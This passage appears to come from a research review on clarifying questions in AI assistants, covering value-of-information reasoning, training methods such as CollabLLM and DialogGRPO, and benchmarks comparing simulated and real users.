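The simplest remedy is to tell models to ask clarifying questions. Models then ask more often, which suggests that they can ask but tend not to, but it is difficult to get them to ask when a question is needed.

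When Shaikh and colleagues instructed GPT-3.5 to ask clarifying and follow-up questions, follow-up questions rose from 10.8% to 42.3% of its messages, about one and a half times the human rate. The model's agreement with people on where to ask them also rose, from 12 to 26, but people still agreed with each other more. For clarifying questions, the model's agreement with people was slightly worse than chance.

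VagueBench shows the problem more clearly because it includes complete requests. Without special instructions, Qwen3.5-27B, an open model, asked questions about only 1.6% of the requests with an unclear goal. With a prompt encouraging questions, it asked them about 38.4% of those requests and 47.2% of the vaguest requests, but also about 42.8% of the complete ones. Whether the prompted model asked a question was therefore almost unrelated to whether the request was unclear.

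The same thing happened with data analysis agents. *Ambig-DS* (2026) compared a prompt that encouraged questions with one that discouraged them. With the first prompt, agents asked many questions about both ambiguous and clear tasks. With the second, they asked fewer unnecessary questions, but often failed to ask useful ones too and instead chose an interpretation without saying so. On clear tasks, most of the unnecessary questions asked about style, repeated information the agent already had, or requested guidance beyond the scope of the task.

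Extra questions can still improve the result. In *Beyond Correctness* (2026), an agent had to ask a set number of questions before it wrote a database query. More questions helped because the agent would otherwise have submitted its query too soon, but each additional question tended to help less. When told to ask ten, the agent asked an average of 4.8 that addressed real ambiguities, 2.9 about things that didn't matter and 1.8 that the user couldn't answer, so about half the questions a user would have to read didn't clarify the request.

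Some models ask too many questions even without special encouragement. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* cites separate research in which GPT-5.2 asked more than it needed to and gained the least from each question. In the paper's own office tasks, GPT-5.2 succeeded in 3% of sessions and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 11%, although Claude asked less than half as often. The models differ in many other ways, so this doesn't show that better questions caused the gap.

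Asking a question also doesn't always help the user get what they want. *Ask, Don't Equip* (2026) examined a project in which one person worked with Claude Code to make software run faster. The agent asked 35 structured questions, and 24 of them included an option to accept the current result or stop. The large improvements came after the person asked questions that sent the agent to a different part of the system or challenged its claim that no further progress was possible.

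## When is a clarifying question worth asking, and which one?

A model told to ask more questions will do so, but many of them will be pointless. To choose its questions well, an assistant has to estimate how useful each answer would be. Decision theorists formalized this in the 1960s as the value of information, which is how much better the best decision is expected to be with the answer than without it.

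### What an answer is worth

Suppose again that 60% of the people who write "Make this report shorter for the board" want fewer pages and 40% want a one-page summary. The right version is worth 1 and the wrong one 0. An assistant that doesn't ask does best to trim the report, which is worth 0.6 on average. If it asks and always gets a true answer, it always produces the right version, which is worth 1. The value of information is the difference, 0.4, so the assistant should ask if the question's burden on the user is less than 0.4.

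Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, turn this into a general rule for AI agents:

Value of a question = (average worth of the best action after each possible answer) − (worth of the best action now)

The agent asks the question whose value most exceeds the burden of asking it. If no question's value exceeds that burden, the agent acts without asking.

Users can give wrong answers because they misread the question or reply in a hurry. If 10% of answers are wrong, an assistant that follows them produces the right version 90% of the time, and the question is worth 0.3 before subtracting the burden of asking it.

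Now suppose that 95% of users want fewer pages, and that 10% of answers are still wrong. Out of 1,000 users, 950 want fewer pages, and 95 of them say "a summary" by mistake. The other 50 want a summary, and 45 of them say so. Most users who say "a summary" therefore want fewer pages, so the assistant should trim the report whatever the answer, and the question is useless even if answering it takes no effort. An assistant that followed the answers would be right 90% of the time, compared with 95% if it always trimmed the report without asking.

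When two possible mistakes are equally bad, a question is worth asking only if the assistant's best guess is more likely to be wrong than the user's answer. A 10% error rate is believable for answers to a vague question, or for a reply like "yes, short is good." Few people would get a direct question wrong that often, and it would be strange to ignore a user who plainly says "a summary".

### Why reducing uncertainty is not enough

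Many systems choose questions by information gain, the amount an answer is expected to reduce uncertainty, usually measured in bits. The table compares information gain with the value of information.

| Users who want fewer pages | Wrong answers | Worth without asking | Worth after asking, before cost | Value of information | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | None | 0.6 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.97 bits |
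| 60% | 10% | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.51 bits |
| 95% | None | 0.95 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.29 bits |
| 95% | 10% | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 | 0.115 bits |
| 95%, with confidential figures | 10% | 0.7 | 0.875 | 0.175 | 0.115 bits |

In the fourth row, the question reduces uncertainty but never changes what the assistant should do. In the last row, the figures are confidential, and sending them to a board that should have received only a summary is worth −5. The probabilities and the information gain are the same as in the row above, but now the assistant should write a summary if the user asks for one, because a one-in-three chance of leaking the figures is too great a risk.

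*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) shows that information gain is the same as the value of information when an assistant's only aim is to be sure what the user meant. An assistant that also has a task to complete can be sure enough to act while some uncertainty remains.

They also compared expected improvement with information gain as ways to choose questions, using a system called REVOIR. It uses a language model to list five things the user might mean, judge how likely each one is, and simulate the user's answers to several possible questions. REVOIR asks a question only if the expected improvement outweighs the burden of asking. The researchers tested it on ambiguous factual questions, with a language model playing the user. With the small model Llama 3.1 8B and the most generous limit on message length,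 REVOIR asked 5.6 questions per conversation and scored 0.553 for correctness. A version that maximized information gain asked 9.1 and scored 0.536. The difference in correctness is small, so the main benefit was fewer questions for the user.

Information can also affect the outcome without changing the best decision. *From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a candy maker whose glucose syrup has gone up in price. The increase lowers the best possible profit from $3,250 to $2,800, but the best recipe stays the same, so a planner loses nothing by not asking about the price.

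The Ask2Decide benchmark tests whether models can tell which missing facts matter. In each of its 43 planning tasks, someone knows facts that aren't in the request or the records. Some of these facts change the best plan, while others, called twins, sound just as important but don't. In one task, a vehicle has to be back by 10:00 instead of 11:40, which changes the best routes. The twin is a second vehicle's deadline, which the best routes already meet.

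Three of the four models tested asked questions regularly. Before submitting their first plans, they learned 39% to 52% of the facts that mattered and 32% to 41% of the twins, which is only slightly better than asking at random. On the larger tasks, this advantage disappeared. GPT-6.1 Sol asked about 11 questions per task on most of these but learned only 37% of the facts that mattered.

A question can be worth asking for reasons other than learning what the user wants. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) points out that an answer may give an agent permission to act, and that a question may simply be polite. For example, "Shall I send this to the board?" is a sensible question even if the assistant is almost certain the answer is yes.

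### Weighing questions before language models

Researchers built assistants on these principles long before today's language models. One was LookOut, a 1999 scheduling assistant that Horvitz describes in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*. When someone opened an email, LookOut estimated the probability that they wanted to schedule something. Based on that estimate and how much each option would help or hinder the person, it opened the calendar, asked whether they wanted help, or did nothing.

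LookOut chose between acting and doing nothing by comparing what the user would gain from wanted help with what they would lose from an unwanted interruption. For example, if the user would lose a third as much from an interruption as they would gain from wanted help, the system should act whenever the probability that they want help is above 25%.

Soon afterward, Paek and Horvitz applied the same reasoning to grounding in *Conversation as Action Under Uncertainty*. Drawing on Clark's work, they suggested that people seem to weigh the trouble of asking now against the trouble of sorting out a misunderstanding later. Their automated receptionist at Microsoft estimated whether it had the visitor's attention, had heard the words and had understood the goal, so it could match its question to the likely problem. If it might have misheard, it could say, "I'm not sure if I heard you correctly; did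 you want a shuttle?" The paper illustrates this with sample conversations but doesn't measure how much it helped.

### Choosing the form of the question

An assistant can ask an open question, list some options or suggest one reading. It can also state an assumption and act on it without asking.

| Form | Example | Effort for the user | Risk of leading the user | If the assistant hasn't thought of the right reading |
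|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open question | "Shorter in what way?" | High, because the user has to compose an answer | Low | The user can still give it |
| List of options | "Fewer pages, or a one-page summary without the figures?" | Moderate | Some, because the user may settle for the nearest option | The user has to reject every option |
| Suggested reading | "I take it you mean fewer pages?" | Very low if the guess is right | High, because it is easy to say yes | The user has to say no and explain |
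| Stated assumption | "I cut the text and kept the figures. The original is unchanged." | Very low if the guess is right | High, because the work is already done | The user has to notice and correct it |

In a study of 12 languages, Dingemanse and colleagues found that people tend to ask the most specific clarifying question they can. By the reasoning above, this is a good habit when the listener has a good guess about what the speaker meant.

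Suggesting one reading for the person to confirm works less well when there are many possibilities. A "no" identifies the right reading if there are only two, but if ten are equally likely, the first guess is wrong nine times out of ten, and a "no" still leaves nine. A short list works better when a few readings are likely, and an open question when the request could mean almost anything.

A leading question can also draw a wrong answer. Suppose a quarter of the people who want a summary say yes to "I take it you mean fewer pages?" because they are in a hurry or assume that the assistant knows best. The assistant then produces the wrong version for 10% of all users, and the value of the question falls from 0.4 to 0.3. A question that mentions both versions might be better, even though it takes longer to read.

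When none of the options in a clarifying question is right, it matters whether the user feels free to say so. People can easily say "neither" to a colleague, but someone given two buttons in a chat window may just press one. Adding "or something else?" takes only a few words and makes it easier for the user to reject both.

Tests with simulated users can make open questions look worse than they are. In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, Li, Wu and Meng (2026) instructed the simulated user to push back on vague questions. In one example, the user asks for a company's "operating loss carryforward" without giving the year. One model asks, "Could you provide more context?", the user repeats the request, and the model gets the answer wrong. Another model asks which period the user means and gets it right. A real person might well have mentioned the year in reply to the first model's question.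 Ask2Decide's rules similarly allow answers only to questions about a specific object.

### Acting first and making it easy to undo

Sometimes the best way to find out what someone wants is to show them a result. In the earlier calculation, if a wrong version followed by a correction was worth 0.8, guessing was worth 0.92, slightly more than the 0.9 from asking first. That assumed users catch and correct every wrong version. If they catch only half, guessing is worth 0.76. With these numbers, guessing beats asking only if users catch more than about 94% of the wrong versions.

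This is why stating the assumption helps. A user who reads "I cut the text and kept the figures" can see the misunderstanding immediately, without comparing the new report with the old one. Keeping the old report also makes the mistake easier to undo.

An assistant can also do only the part it is fairly sure about. When the user's goal is uncertain, Horvitz recommends "doing less" but doing it correctly. When LookOut couldn't tell which day an email meant, it opened the calendar at the right week and let the user choose. Similarly, an assistant could remove repetition from the board report, which would help with either version, before deciding what to do about the figures.

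REVOIR includes possible corrections in its calculation. When the simulated user could correct a wrong answer, the version built on Llama 3.1 8B needed two to four questions and corrections in total, compared with as many as 5.6 questions when its first answer was final, and its answers were about as good. The other methods Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested needed more questions and corrections when users could correct them. But the simulated user was instructed to correct every answer that missed the point, whereas real people often leave mistakes uncorrected.

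### Scoring a question by its effect on the answer

Value-of-information methods usually have to predict what an answer will do. During training, developers can wait for the answer and measure its effect. CIGAsk, the method that Li and colleagues introduced in September 2026, does this with a score called counterfactual information gain:

Score = log P(correct answer, given the user's reply) − log P(correct answer, without the reply)

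A separate copy of the model, which doesn't change during training, supplies both probabilities. If the reply raises the probability of the correct answer from 20% to 80%, the score is the natural logarithm of 4, or about 1.4. If the reply doesn't help, the score is zero.

This score shows which questions help but gives a model no incentive to start asking. CIGAsk therefore adds a second reward, based on labels that mark each request as ambiguous or clear. The model gains 0.3 for asking about an ambiguous request and loses 0.3 for not asking. It also loses 0.3 for asking about a clear request and gets 0 for answering one directly. A third reward depends on the quality of the final answer.

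The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and tested it on 1,952 questions about financial documents. They scored answer quality from 0 to 1 by how closely the wording matched the correct answer.

| Training | Answer quality | Asked about ambiguous requests | Asked about clear requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating examples only | 0.581 | 0% | 0% |
| Full CIGAsk | 0.795 | 87.3% | 26.0% |
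| Without the score for helpful replies | 0.744 | 76.3% | 16.7% |
| Without the reward based on labels | 0.736 | 17.1% | 3.6% |

The model learned when to ask mostly from the labels. The score for helpful replies mainly made its questions more useful, since answers that followed a question were better with the score than without it.

Only about 16% of the requests in this dataset are ambiguous, so even though the model asked about just 26.0% of the clear ones, they would have accounted for roughly six in ten of its questions. Another small model trained with the same method, Gemma 2 9B, was more selective, asking about 81.3% of ambiguous requests and 3.1% of clear ones. Li and colleagues report a single training run for each version, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

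Counterfactual information gain has the same problem as ordinary information gain. If the probabilities are accurate, the average score over many users, before the researchers cap extreme scores, equals the expected reduction in uncertainty about the correct answer. In the example where 95% of users want fewer pages and 10% of answers are wrong, that average is positive even though asking the question never changes the best decision. The method also treats every unnecessary question as equally bad, whether the user has plenty of time or is driving.

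### Telling the model what a question costs

Berant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play*, trained a model to take into account two penalties given with each request, one for asking a question and one for each word in its final answer. The model can answer directly, give answers for several readings of the request, or ask one question first. Its reward is the accuracy of the answer, from 0 to 100, minus both penalties.

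In the board example, guessing would score 60 before counting words. If the penalty for a question is 20 points, asking first scores 80. If the penalty for each word is 0.1 points, adding a 300-word summary to the trimmed report loses 30 points, so sending both versions scores 70. Asking is therefore best, but if the penalty for a question were 35 points, sending both would be better.

During training, Gemma 2 9B had conversations with a simulated user under different penalties. For each request, the researchers found the approach that scored best on average across every possible meaning of the request, then trained the model on the most successful conversations that used that approach. Without averaging, a model that guessed correctly once would learn to guess.

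On a set of factual questions, the trained model asked about 55% of ambiguous requests when there was no penalty for asking, 43% when the penalty was 2 points and 18% when it was 20. It also adjusted sensibly to penalties it hadn't seen in training. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had only written instructions, asked more as the penalty rose, from 24% to 50%. Gemini 3 Flash asked less, but its drop from 34% to 22% was smaller than the trained model's.

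On ambiguous financial questions, the trained model scored 54.3 after penalties for asking, compared with 42.4 for its base model when it never asked and 45.5 when it always asked. The trained model was less reliable on individual requests. When raising the penalty for a question from 0 to 20 changed the best approach, the model switched correctly in only 62% of cases for the financial questions and 45% for the factual ones. Berant and colleagues also leave open how the penalty would be set. Few users could say how many points a question is worth to them, so an assistant would have to infer it from their behavior or the situation.

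### When the assistant is sure and wrong

All these calculations depend on knowing what the user might mean and how likely each reading is. Suppose the assistant estimates that 95% of users want fewer pages, when the true figure is 60%. It will value a perfectly reliable question at 0.05, less than the 0.1 penalty for asking, and so trim the report without asking. Users will then get an average of 0.6 instead of the 0.9 they would have got if it had asked, and the calculation won't reveal the mistake. If the assistant hasn't considered that the user might want a summary, it will see no reason to ask.

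Current methods get this information in ways that may not work outside a test. Berant and colleagues took the possible readings from datasets and treated them as equally likely during training. Dong and colleagues asked language models to estimate the probabilities, and found these estimates reasonably accurate for guessing animals but less so for diagnosing diseases.

Bad estimates can also make an agent ask too many questions. The method that Dong and colleagues tested usually matched or beat hand-tuned alternatives. But in a guessing game with Gemini 2.5 Flash, with a penalty of 0.2 per question, it scored −0.96, while an agent that asked nothing scored 0. With accurate estimates, the method should do at least as well as that agent on average, so its estimates of the answers' value were probably too high.

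Judging questions one at a time causes a different problem, because the value of a fact can depend on what else the assistant knows. In one Ask2Decide task, a 25-minute limit on each ride doesn't change the best plan for an agent that knows only the records, but it does once the agent knows the other missing facts. An agent that considers only the next question could dismiss a question about the limit as useless and never return to it.

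People have the same blind spot and rely on the speaker to object. An assistant can also learn from objections. If users kept correcting the automated receptionist that Paek and Horvitz built, it became less likely to act on its guesses in similar situations. REVOIR, by contrast, treats a correction as less likely the more confident it is, so it predicts approval even when it is confidently wrong.

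Stating assumptions is useful here because the assistant doesn't have to suspect a problem first. It can write "I kept all the figures" even when it is sure the user wanted them, and a user who wanted a summary can then object before the report goes to the board.

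## Can models be trained to ask useful questions?

Clarifying questions tend to look worse than answers to a judge who doesn't see the rest of the conversation. *CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who wants a function that splits a text file into words using NLTK, a programming library. One reply immediately provides code that also converts the text to lowercase and removes punctuation and common words, which the user hadn't requested. Another reply asks how the user wants to split the text and handle errors.

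An AI judge rated the code as more helpful than the question. Both replies scored zero on a test of whether the task was done, because the code was wrong and the question contained no code. But when the researchers simulated the next two or three turns of each conversation, the question scored much higher, because the user's answer led to a working program.

Most methods for training models to ask questions score a question by the final response it makes possible. For example, "Do you mean fewer pages, or a one-page summary?" would be scored on the finished board report.

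### Judging a question by the next answer

*Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* (Zhang, Knox and Choi, 2024) proposed that labelers judge a model's clarifying question by the final answer it leads to. Each labeler answers the question according to their own reading of the request, sees the model's final answer, and decides whether it is what they wanted. The preferred reply is the one that satisfies the most labelers, and if a question and a direct answer tie, the direct answer is preferred.

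In the board example, the trimmed report satisfies 60% of labelers and the question satisfies all of them, so the question wins under the new method, although it lost in pairwise comparisons. The drawback is that the user's effort in answering counts only in a tie, so even if 99% of users wanted fewer pages, the question would still win by 100% to 99%.

The researchers simulated the labelers, using Google search queries for which people had found several correct answers. They created one simulated user for each answer, so a rare reading counted as much as a common one. Three small open models learned to ask questions by imitating examples, then wrote six questions for each query. The researchers used direct preference optimization to train each model further on its own questions, and compared two ways of ranking those questions. One used an existing reward model trained on 3.8 million comparisons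 of single replies. The other ranked them by whether the simulated users ended up with the right answers.

The table shows how well each model's final answers matched the ones users expected, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Model | Answers directly | Imitates example questions | Further training, ranked by reward model | Further training, ranked by final answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 21.1 | 25.9 | 28.3 | 32.8 |
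| Llama 3 8B | 24.8 | 31.5 | 30.9 | 36.5 |
| Gemma 7B | 21.1 | 28.8 | 29.5 | 33.9 |

Ranking questions by the final answers improved every model by at least five points. Ranking the same questions with the reward model improved Llama 2 by 2.4 points and made little difference to the others.

Some of the benefit of asking may come from something other than resolving ambiguity. On queries with only one correct answer, Llama 3 scored 31.2 when it answered directly and 42.9 when it asked first. Zhang, Knox and Choi conclude that questions can help even when a query is clear. But the simulated users may have given hints. GPT-4, which played them in the test, had the right answer before it replied, and the researchers rejected only replies that contained the answer.

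The method was better at teaching models what to ask than when to ask. When a version of Llama 2 could either answer or ask a question, it asked one for 56% of queries. Its choices matched human labels of query ambiguity 53.7% of the time, compared with 52.1% for asking at random at the same rate.

### Questions about personal preferences

Many requests have no list of correct answers to check against. *STaR-GATE* (Andukuri, Fränken and colleagues, 2024) dealt with this by inventing both the users and their ideal answers. GPT-4 wrote descriptions of 110 people, such as Zara, an astrophysicist who likes sailing. It then took everyday requests, such as how to prepare for a job interview, and wrote an ideal answer to each one for each person.

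Mistral 7B, which couldn't see the description, asked up to three questions, and another model replied as the person. The researchers ran ten conversations for each person and request, and kept the one with the highest score:

Score = log P(ideal answer, given the request and the conversation)

They trained Mistral on the winning conversations and its own final answers, then repeated the process with the new version. After two rounds, GPT-4 preferred the trained model's answers to the original's on 72% of tasks. That share fell to 65% and 62% when two other models played the person.

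Better questions explain only part of this gain. When the original model answered using conversations in which the trained model had asked the questions, its win rate peaked at 57% and fell back to 50% after a third round. Andukuri and colleagues think the original model had not learned to use the information in the conversations.

Two variations show how this kind of training can go wrong. A model trained only on the questions lost the ability to answer and kept asking questions. A model trained on GPT-4's ideal answers began to make up facts about the user, because those answers contained details that had never come up in the conversation.

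The score also depends on how sensible the ideal answer is. Zara's ideal answer is advice to find a relaxing routine before the interview, "just as sailing calms you." A question about hobbies would make that answer more probable but might do little to help her get the job.

### Looking several turns ahead

To estimate how a reply affects the rest of a conversation, Wu and colleagues had GPT-4o mini play the user and continue from each possible reply. They scored a reply by averaging over these continuations:

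Score = average of (success at the task − penalty for length + rating for interactivity)

Success might mean that the final code passes its tests. The penalty grows with the amount of text the user has to read and write, up to a maximum of 1. An AI judge rates interactivity from 0 to 1. Looking more turns ahead generally gave better results but took more computation, and the researchers found two turns a good compromise.

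They used these scores to train Llama 3.1 8B to edit documents, write code and solve math problems. In simulated conversations, the final version solved 13.0% of coding problems and 16.5% of math problems, compared with 11.0% and 12.5% for the original model with a prompt that encouraged questions. Interactivity in document editing rose much more, from 62 to 92 out of 100, but interactivity was part of what the training rewarded.

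The researchers also tested the trained model, CollabLLM, with 201 people, who each used one of three assistants to write a blog post, a piece of creative writing or a personal statement. Among CollabLLM users, 56.9% rated their document 9 or higher out of 10, compared with 39.3% of those who used the original model. CollabLLM users also finished 10.4% faster than people with the original model and 15.6% faster than people with the prompted model, which often asked unnecessary questions. One participant liked that CollabLLM raised things they had never thought of, while another complained that it asked for information they had already given.

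The habit of asking carried over unevenly to other tasks. Given questions about short passages, a version of CollabLLM trained only on coding asked for clarification on about 53% of the ambiguous questions and 28% of the clear ones. The original model did so on about 16% and 10%, so training made it ask more often and distinguish better between the two. But when Zhang, Bao and colleagues tested CollabLLM on VagueBench, a collection of requests from which they had removed known information, it asked for clarification on only 3.2% of requests with an unclear goal and 4.4% of those that also lacked most details.

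### Rewarding the question itself

Simulating conversations throughout training takes a lot of computation, and some methods reward a model without waiting to see whether the user's task succeeds. *SpeakRL* (Acikgoz, Oh and colleagues, 2025), for example, rewards the format of the model's output and the quality of its question. A program checks that the model has put its private reasoning and its question between the correct markers, in the right order. An AI judge then rates the question on criteria such as relevance, clarity and specificity.

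The researchers trained Qwen2.5 7B this way on artificial conversations about bookings and other travel tasks. Its success rate with simulated customers rose from 25.6% to 46.2%, and the average conversation shortened from 8.1 turns to 5.8. Direct preference optimization reached 45.7%. It used pairs of conversations with the same goal, one that succeeded with a clarifying question and one that failed without one. The difference between the methods was well within the margin of error, so rewarding the form and wording of questions may have added little to what the model learned from the pairs.

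The marker check can't teach a model when not to ask a question, because only a reply that contains one can get full marks. Acikgoz and colleagues acknowledge that their rewards don't penalize unnecessary questions. They also used Claude Sonnet 4 to write the training conversations, judge the questions and play the customers, so the trained model may have partly adapted to Claude's habits.

Other researchers have focused on when to ask. Qiu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Pause or Fabricate?*, removed a necessary fact from math problems and rewarded models for noticing. This reward halved with each wasted turn, and models lost points if they said something was missing from a complete problem. They earned a further reward for solving an incomplete problem once they had the missing fact.

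After training, Qwen2.5 1.5B detected that information was missing in 90.8% of incomplete problems, up from 4.6%, and solved 61.6% of them, up from 1.8%. But the model only had to write "insufficient information" to receive exactly the fact it needed. Like a listener who says "Huh?", it did not have to specify what was missing.

Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026), in *Asking What Matters*, focused on what to ask. When they removed different kinds of information from reports of software problems, a coding agent's success rate fell from 43.8% to 23.7%. Removing error messages appeared to lower it the most, though the ranking was uncertain. They also looked at which questions users could answer. For example, knowing a program's internal state might help, but few people who report a problem could describe it.

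They then trained a small model to ask for information that was likely to matter and that users could provide. With the small model's questions, the agent fixed 36.8% of the problems, about as many as with GPT-5's. The small model asked an average of 3.0 questions, compared with 5.1 for GPT-5. The researchers counted a question as answerable if the full report contained the answer, which only approximates what the person who wrote the report would know.

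### Comparing questions at the same point

A conversation can succeed despite a wasted question, so its final result says little about which questions helped. DialogGRPO, the method that Zhang, Bao and colleagues introduced along with VagueBench, compares several questions that a model could ask at the same point. Suppose a user wants the board report to have fewer pages, keep its figures and use simpler wording, but writes only "Make this report shorter for the board." Training then works as follows:

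1. A stronger model, which can see the three hidden facts, proposes several questions.
2. A simulated user replies to each question, and the researchers record which facts the reply reveals. A question that reveals nothing remains in the comparison as a bad example.
3. Each new set of known facts becomes a point in a graph, and the stronger model proposes new questions from there. Two routes that reveal the same facts in a different order meet at the same point. A route ends when the known facts are enough for a good answer or the conversation reaches its maximum length.
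4. Each question gets a score, made up of immediate credit for the facts it reveals and the average result of the conversations that continue from it. The result is how well the final answer covers what the user wanted, from 0 to 1, minus a small charge for each question.
5. The researchers compare each score with those of the other questions at the same point. They subtract the group's average and divide by its standard deviation, which measures how spread out the scores are.
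6. The model learns to imitate the questions, with much more weight on the better ones.

At the start of the board conversation, the scoring might add 0.1 for each revealed fact and subtract 0.05 for each question (these numbers are invented). A question that reveals nothing would get the average later result of the other questions, minus 0.05.

| Question | Facts revealed | Immediate credit | Later result | Score | Relative score | Weight in training |
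|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Fewer pages or a summary, and should the figures stay?" | 2 | 0.2 | 0.85 | 1.05 | +1.34 | 3.8 |
| "Should I simplify the wording?" | 1 | 0.1 | 0.75 | 0.85 | −0.27 | 0.77 |
| "Who is on the board?" | 0 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 | −1.07 | 0.34 |

Each question's weight is the exponential of its relative score, so the best question counts about 11 times as much as the worst. The researchers build the graph once, before training, so they don't need a simulated user during training.

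The next table shows how often Qwen3.5-27B asked a question on VagueBench.

| Version | Goal unclear | Goal unclear and most details missing | Complete request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.6% | 2.0% | 1.6% |
| Imitates the best conversations | 82.0% | 85.6% | 6.4% |
| DialogGRPO | 88.4% | 91.2% | 5.2% |

This is a large improvement on prompting, which had made the same model ask about complete requests as often as about vague ones. Most of the improvement came from imitating the best conversations in the graph. Comparing questions at each point added about six percentage points and made the questions somewhat more productive, though each still recovered less than one hidden fact on average.

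Both parts of the score helped. Without the lookahead, the final answers covered less of what users wanted. Without the immediate credit, the model recovered fewer facts per question when the goal was unclear.

The final answers also improved. Their coverage of what the user wanted rose from 0.49 to 0.64 when the goal was unclear, but it also rose from 0.58 to 0.74 on complete requests, where the model seldom asked anything. Training must therefore have improved the answers in some way that didn't depend on questions, and that improvement could account for the whole gain when the goal was unclear. It is less likely to explain the gain on the vaguest requests, where coverage rose from 0.38 to 0.67.

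The skill transferred only partly to AmbigQA, a set of factual questions, some of which have more than one reading. After the same training, Qwen asked for clarification on 16.3% of the ambiguous questions and Gemma 3 27B on 34.4%, both up from 1.1%. The published scores imply that roughly two-thirds of each model's clarifying questions were about ambiguous items. Asking at random would have been almost as accurate, because 60% of the items are ambiguous in the version of AmbigQA that Zhang, Knox and Choi used.

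One possible reason is that the vague requests in VagueBench, such as "Help me work on this article," are obviously incomplete, whereas an ambiguous factual question can look complete.

### How simulated users differ from people

Most of these results depend on simulated users who know exactly what they want. The simulated user in VagueBench has a list of hidden facts and reveals each one when a question matches it. It never misreads a question or gives a false answer, and it responds to questions that match nothing with something like "I haven't decided yet." Zhang, Bao and colleagues say their results are probably an upper limit, because real people may answer only in part, change the subject or refuse to elaborate.

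Real users also write differently from simulated ones. *AutoSim* (2026) compared the two in searches for information and found that simulated users averaged 37.5 words per message, while real users averaged 12.8. Telling the model that simulated the users to be brief or showing it real messages changed the averages, but a program could still easily tell its conversations from real ones.

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) found similar differences in customer service. When GPT-4o played the customer, 1% of its messages were short and 49% were polite, compared with 29% and 15% of messages from people. The paper concludes that such simulators create an "easy mode" for the agents they test. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) also found a large gap between real users and 24 simulators on coding and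 writing tasks.

Because of these differences, training with simulated users is likely to make questions seem more useful and less burdensome than they would be with real people, unless developers add a realistic penalty for asking. A simulated user's long, cooperative reply may provide facts that the question didn't request, so even a poor question seems useful. Simulated users also don't get tired of answering.

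### Does the training help real people?

Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, tested how much the choice of simulated user matters when training an assistant. They trained copies of the same small model, Qwen2.5 3B, and varied only the simulated user. One copy was trained with a language model prompted to play a user, and another with a model trained to imitate users' messages in WildChat, a collection of real conversations with AI assistants.

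The researchers then asked 283 people to write with two assistants side by side for at least five turns and choose the better reply each time. The assistant trained with the role-playing model won 50.6% of its comparisons with the untrained assistant, which is no better than chance. The assistant trained with the imitation of real users won 58.1% of its comparisons with the untrained assistant and 57.3% of those with the assistant trained with the role-playing model.

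This did not show in the training scores. The assistant trained with a role-playing model improved from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100 when paired with that model. With the imitation of real users, it scored only 72.9, while the assistant trained with that imitation scored 82.5. Giving the role-playing model varied personalities helped somewhat, but replacing it with a larger model did not.

CollabLLM was also trained with a role-playing model as the user, and people still preferred it to the original model. Role-play can therefore sometimes work. It may have worked here because Wu and colleagues used a different reward and told the role-playing model to copy the style of the user's earlier messages. But because the results conflict, success with a simulated user is weak evidence of success with people.

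Neither study isolates the effect of clarifying questions. Participants in both judged whole replies or finished documents, and those in the study by Suh and colleagues often explained their choices by length, organization or tone. Both studies also used small models and tested them on writing tasks, where a misunderstanding does little harm. A stronger test would have each person start with a need of their own, let only some of the assistants ask questions, and check later whether each person got what they needed.

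### Long projects with missing requirements

Questions should matter more when a misunderstanding could waste days of work. In *SWE-Clar*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) built 100 programming tasks from real freelance jobs on Upwork that had each paid at least $4,000. An AI agent gets an incomplete request and can question a simulated client without limit, but must then write the software with no further contact.

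After each agent has finished asking questions, the researchers evaluate it in two ways. One copy writes the software, which has to pass every test. Another copy answers questions about what the client wants, which shows whether the agent understood the replies it got. The researchers keep the copies separate so that these questions don't give extra hints to the one writing the software.

GPT-6 Astra did best of the nine models, passing 67% of the tasks and scoring 87.5% on the questions about the client's requirements. Claude Opus 5 passed 63% and scored 84.0%. Models that understood the requirements better generally built better software, but this may be because the strongest models are better at both. The results also don't show how many of Astra's 33 failures came from misunderstandings rather than coding mistakes.

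The agents had unusually good conditions. They had instructions to clarify important details, and a second AI model checked each of the client's replies for accuracy before the agent saw it. In the real conversations behind the tasks, an average of 69% of the requirements that clients added after the initial request appeared in the first quarter of the recorded period. The rest came later, possibly because the client hadn't thought of them yet. The simulated client had every requirement from the start, so an agent could get them all before it began work.

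### Which jobs of repair training leaves out

The table applies the six jobs of repair to these training methods.

| Job | Does training reward it? |
|---|---|
| Signal trouble | Yes, most directly in *Pause or Fabricate?* |
| Locate it | Usually, because a specific question gets a more useful reply |
| Propose a reading | Only if doing so gets useful information |
| Have it confirmed | Rarely |
| Correct it after seeing the result | Only if the simulated conversation continues after an answer |
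| Leave a shared record | No, beyond the current conversation |

DialogGRPO can discourage a model from confirming what it has understood. If the user has already mentioned the figures and the model asks, "So the figures stay in?", the reply reveals no new fact, and the question counts as a wasted turn. Checking is pointless when the simulated user never makes mistakes, but a real user may have misread the previous question, and a quick check could catch the misunderstanding before it ruins the report.

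Most of the methods also stop when the model answers, so they can't teach it to recognize a correction like "No, I meant fewer pages" or recover from it. CollabLLM's training is an exception, because the simulated user can object to an answer and continue the conversation. But this user has a precisely defined goal and can compare every answer with it, so the model may learn to expect more corrections than real people make.

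None of the methods rewards a model for remembering an answer in later conversations. An assistant trained in any of these ways would have to ask the same person again next month what "shorter" means, unless it had a note of the answer.

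## Does interactive preference elicitation find out what people want?

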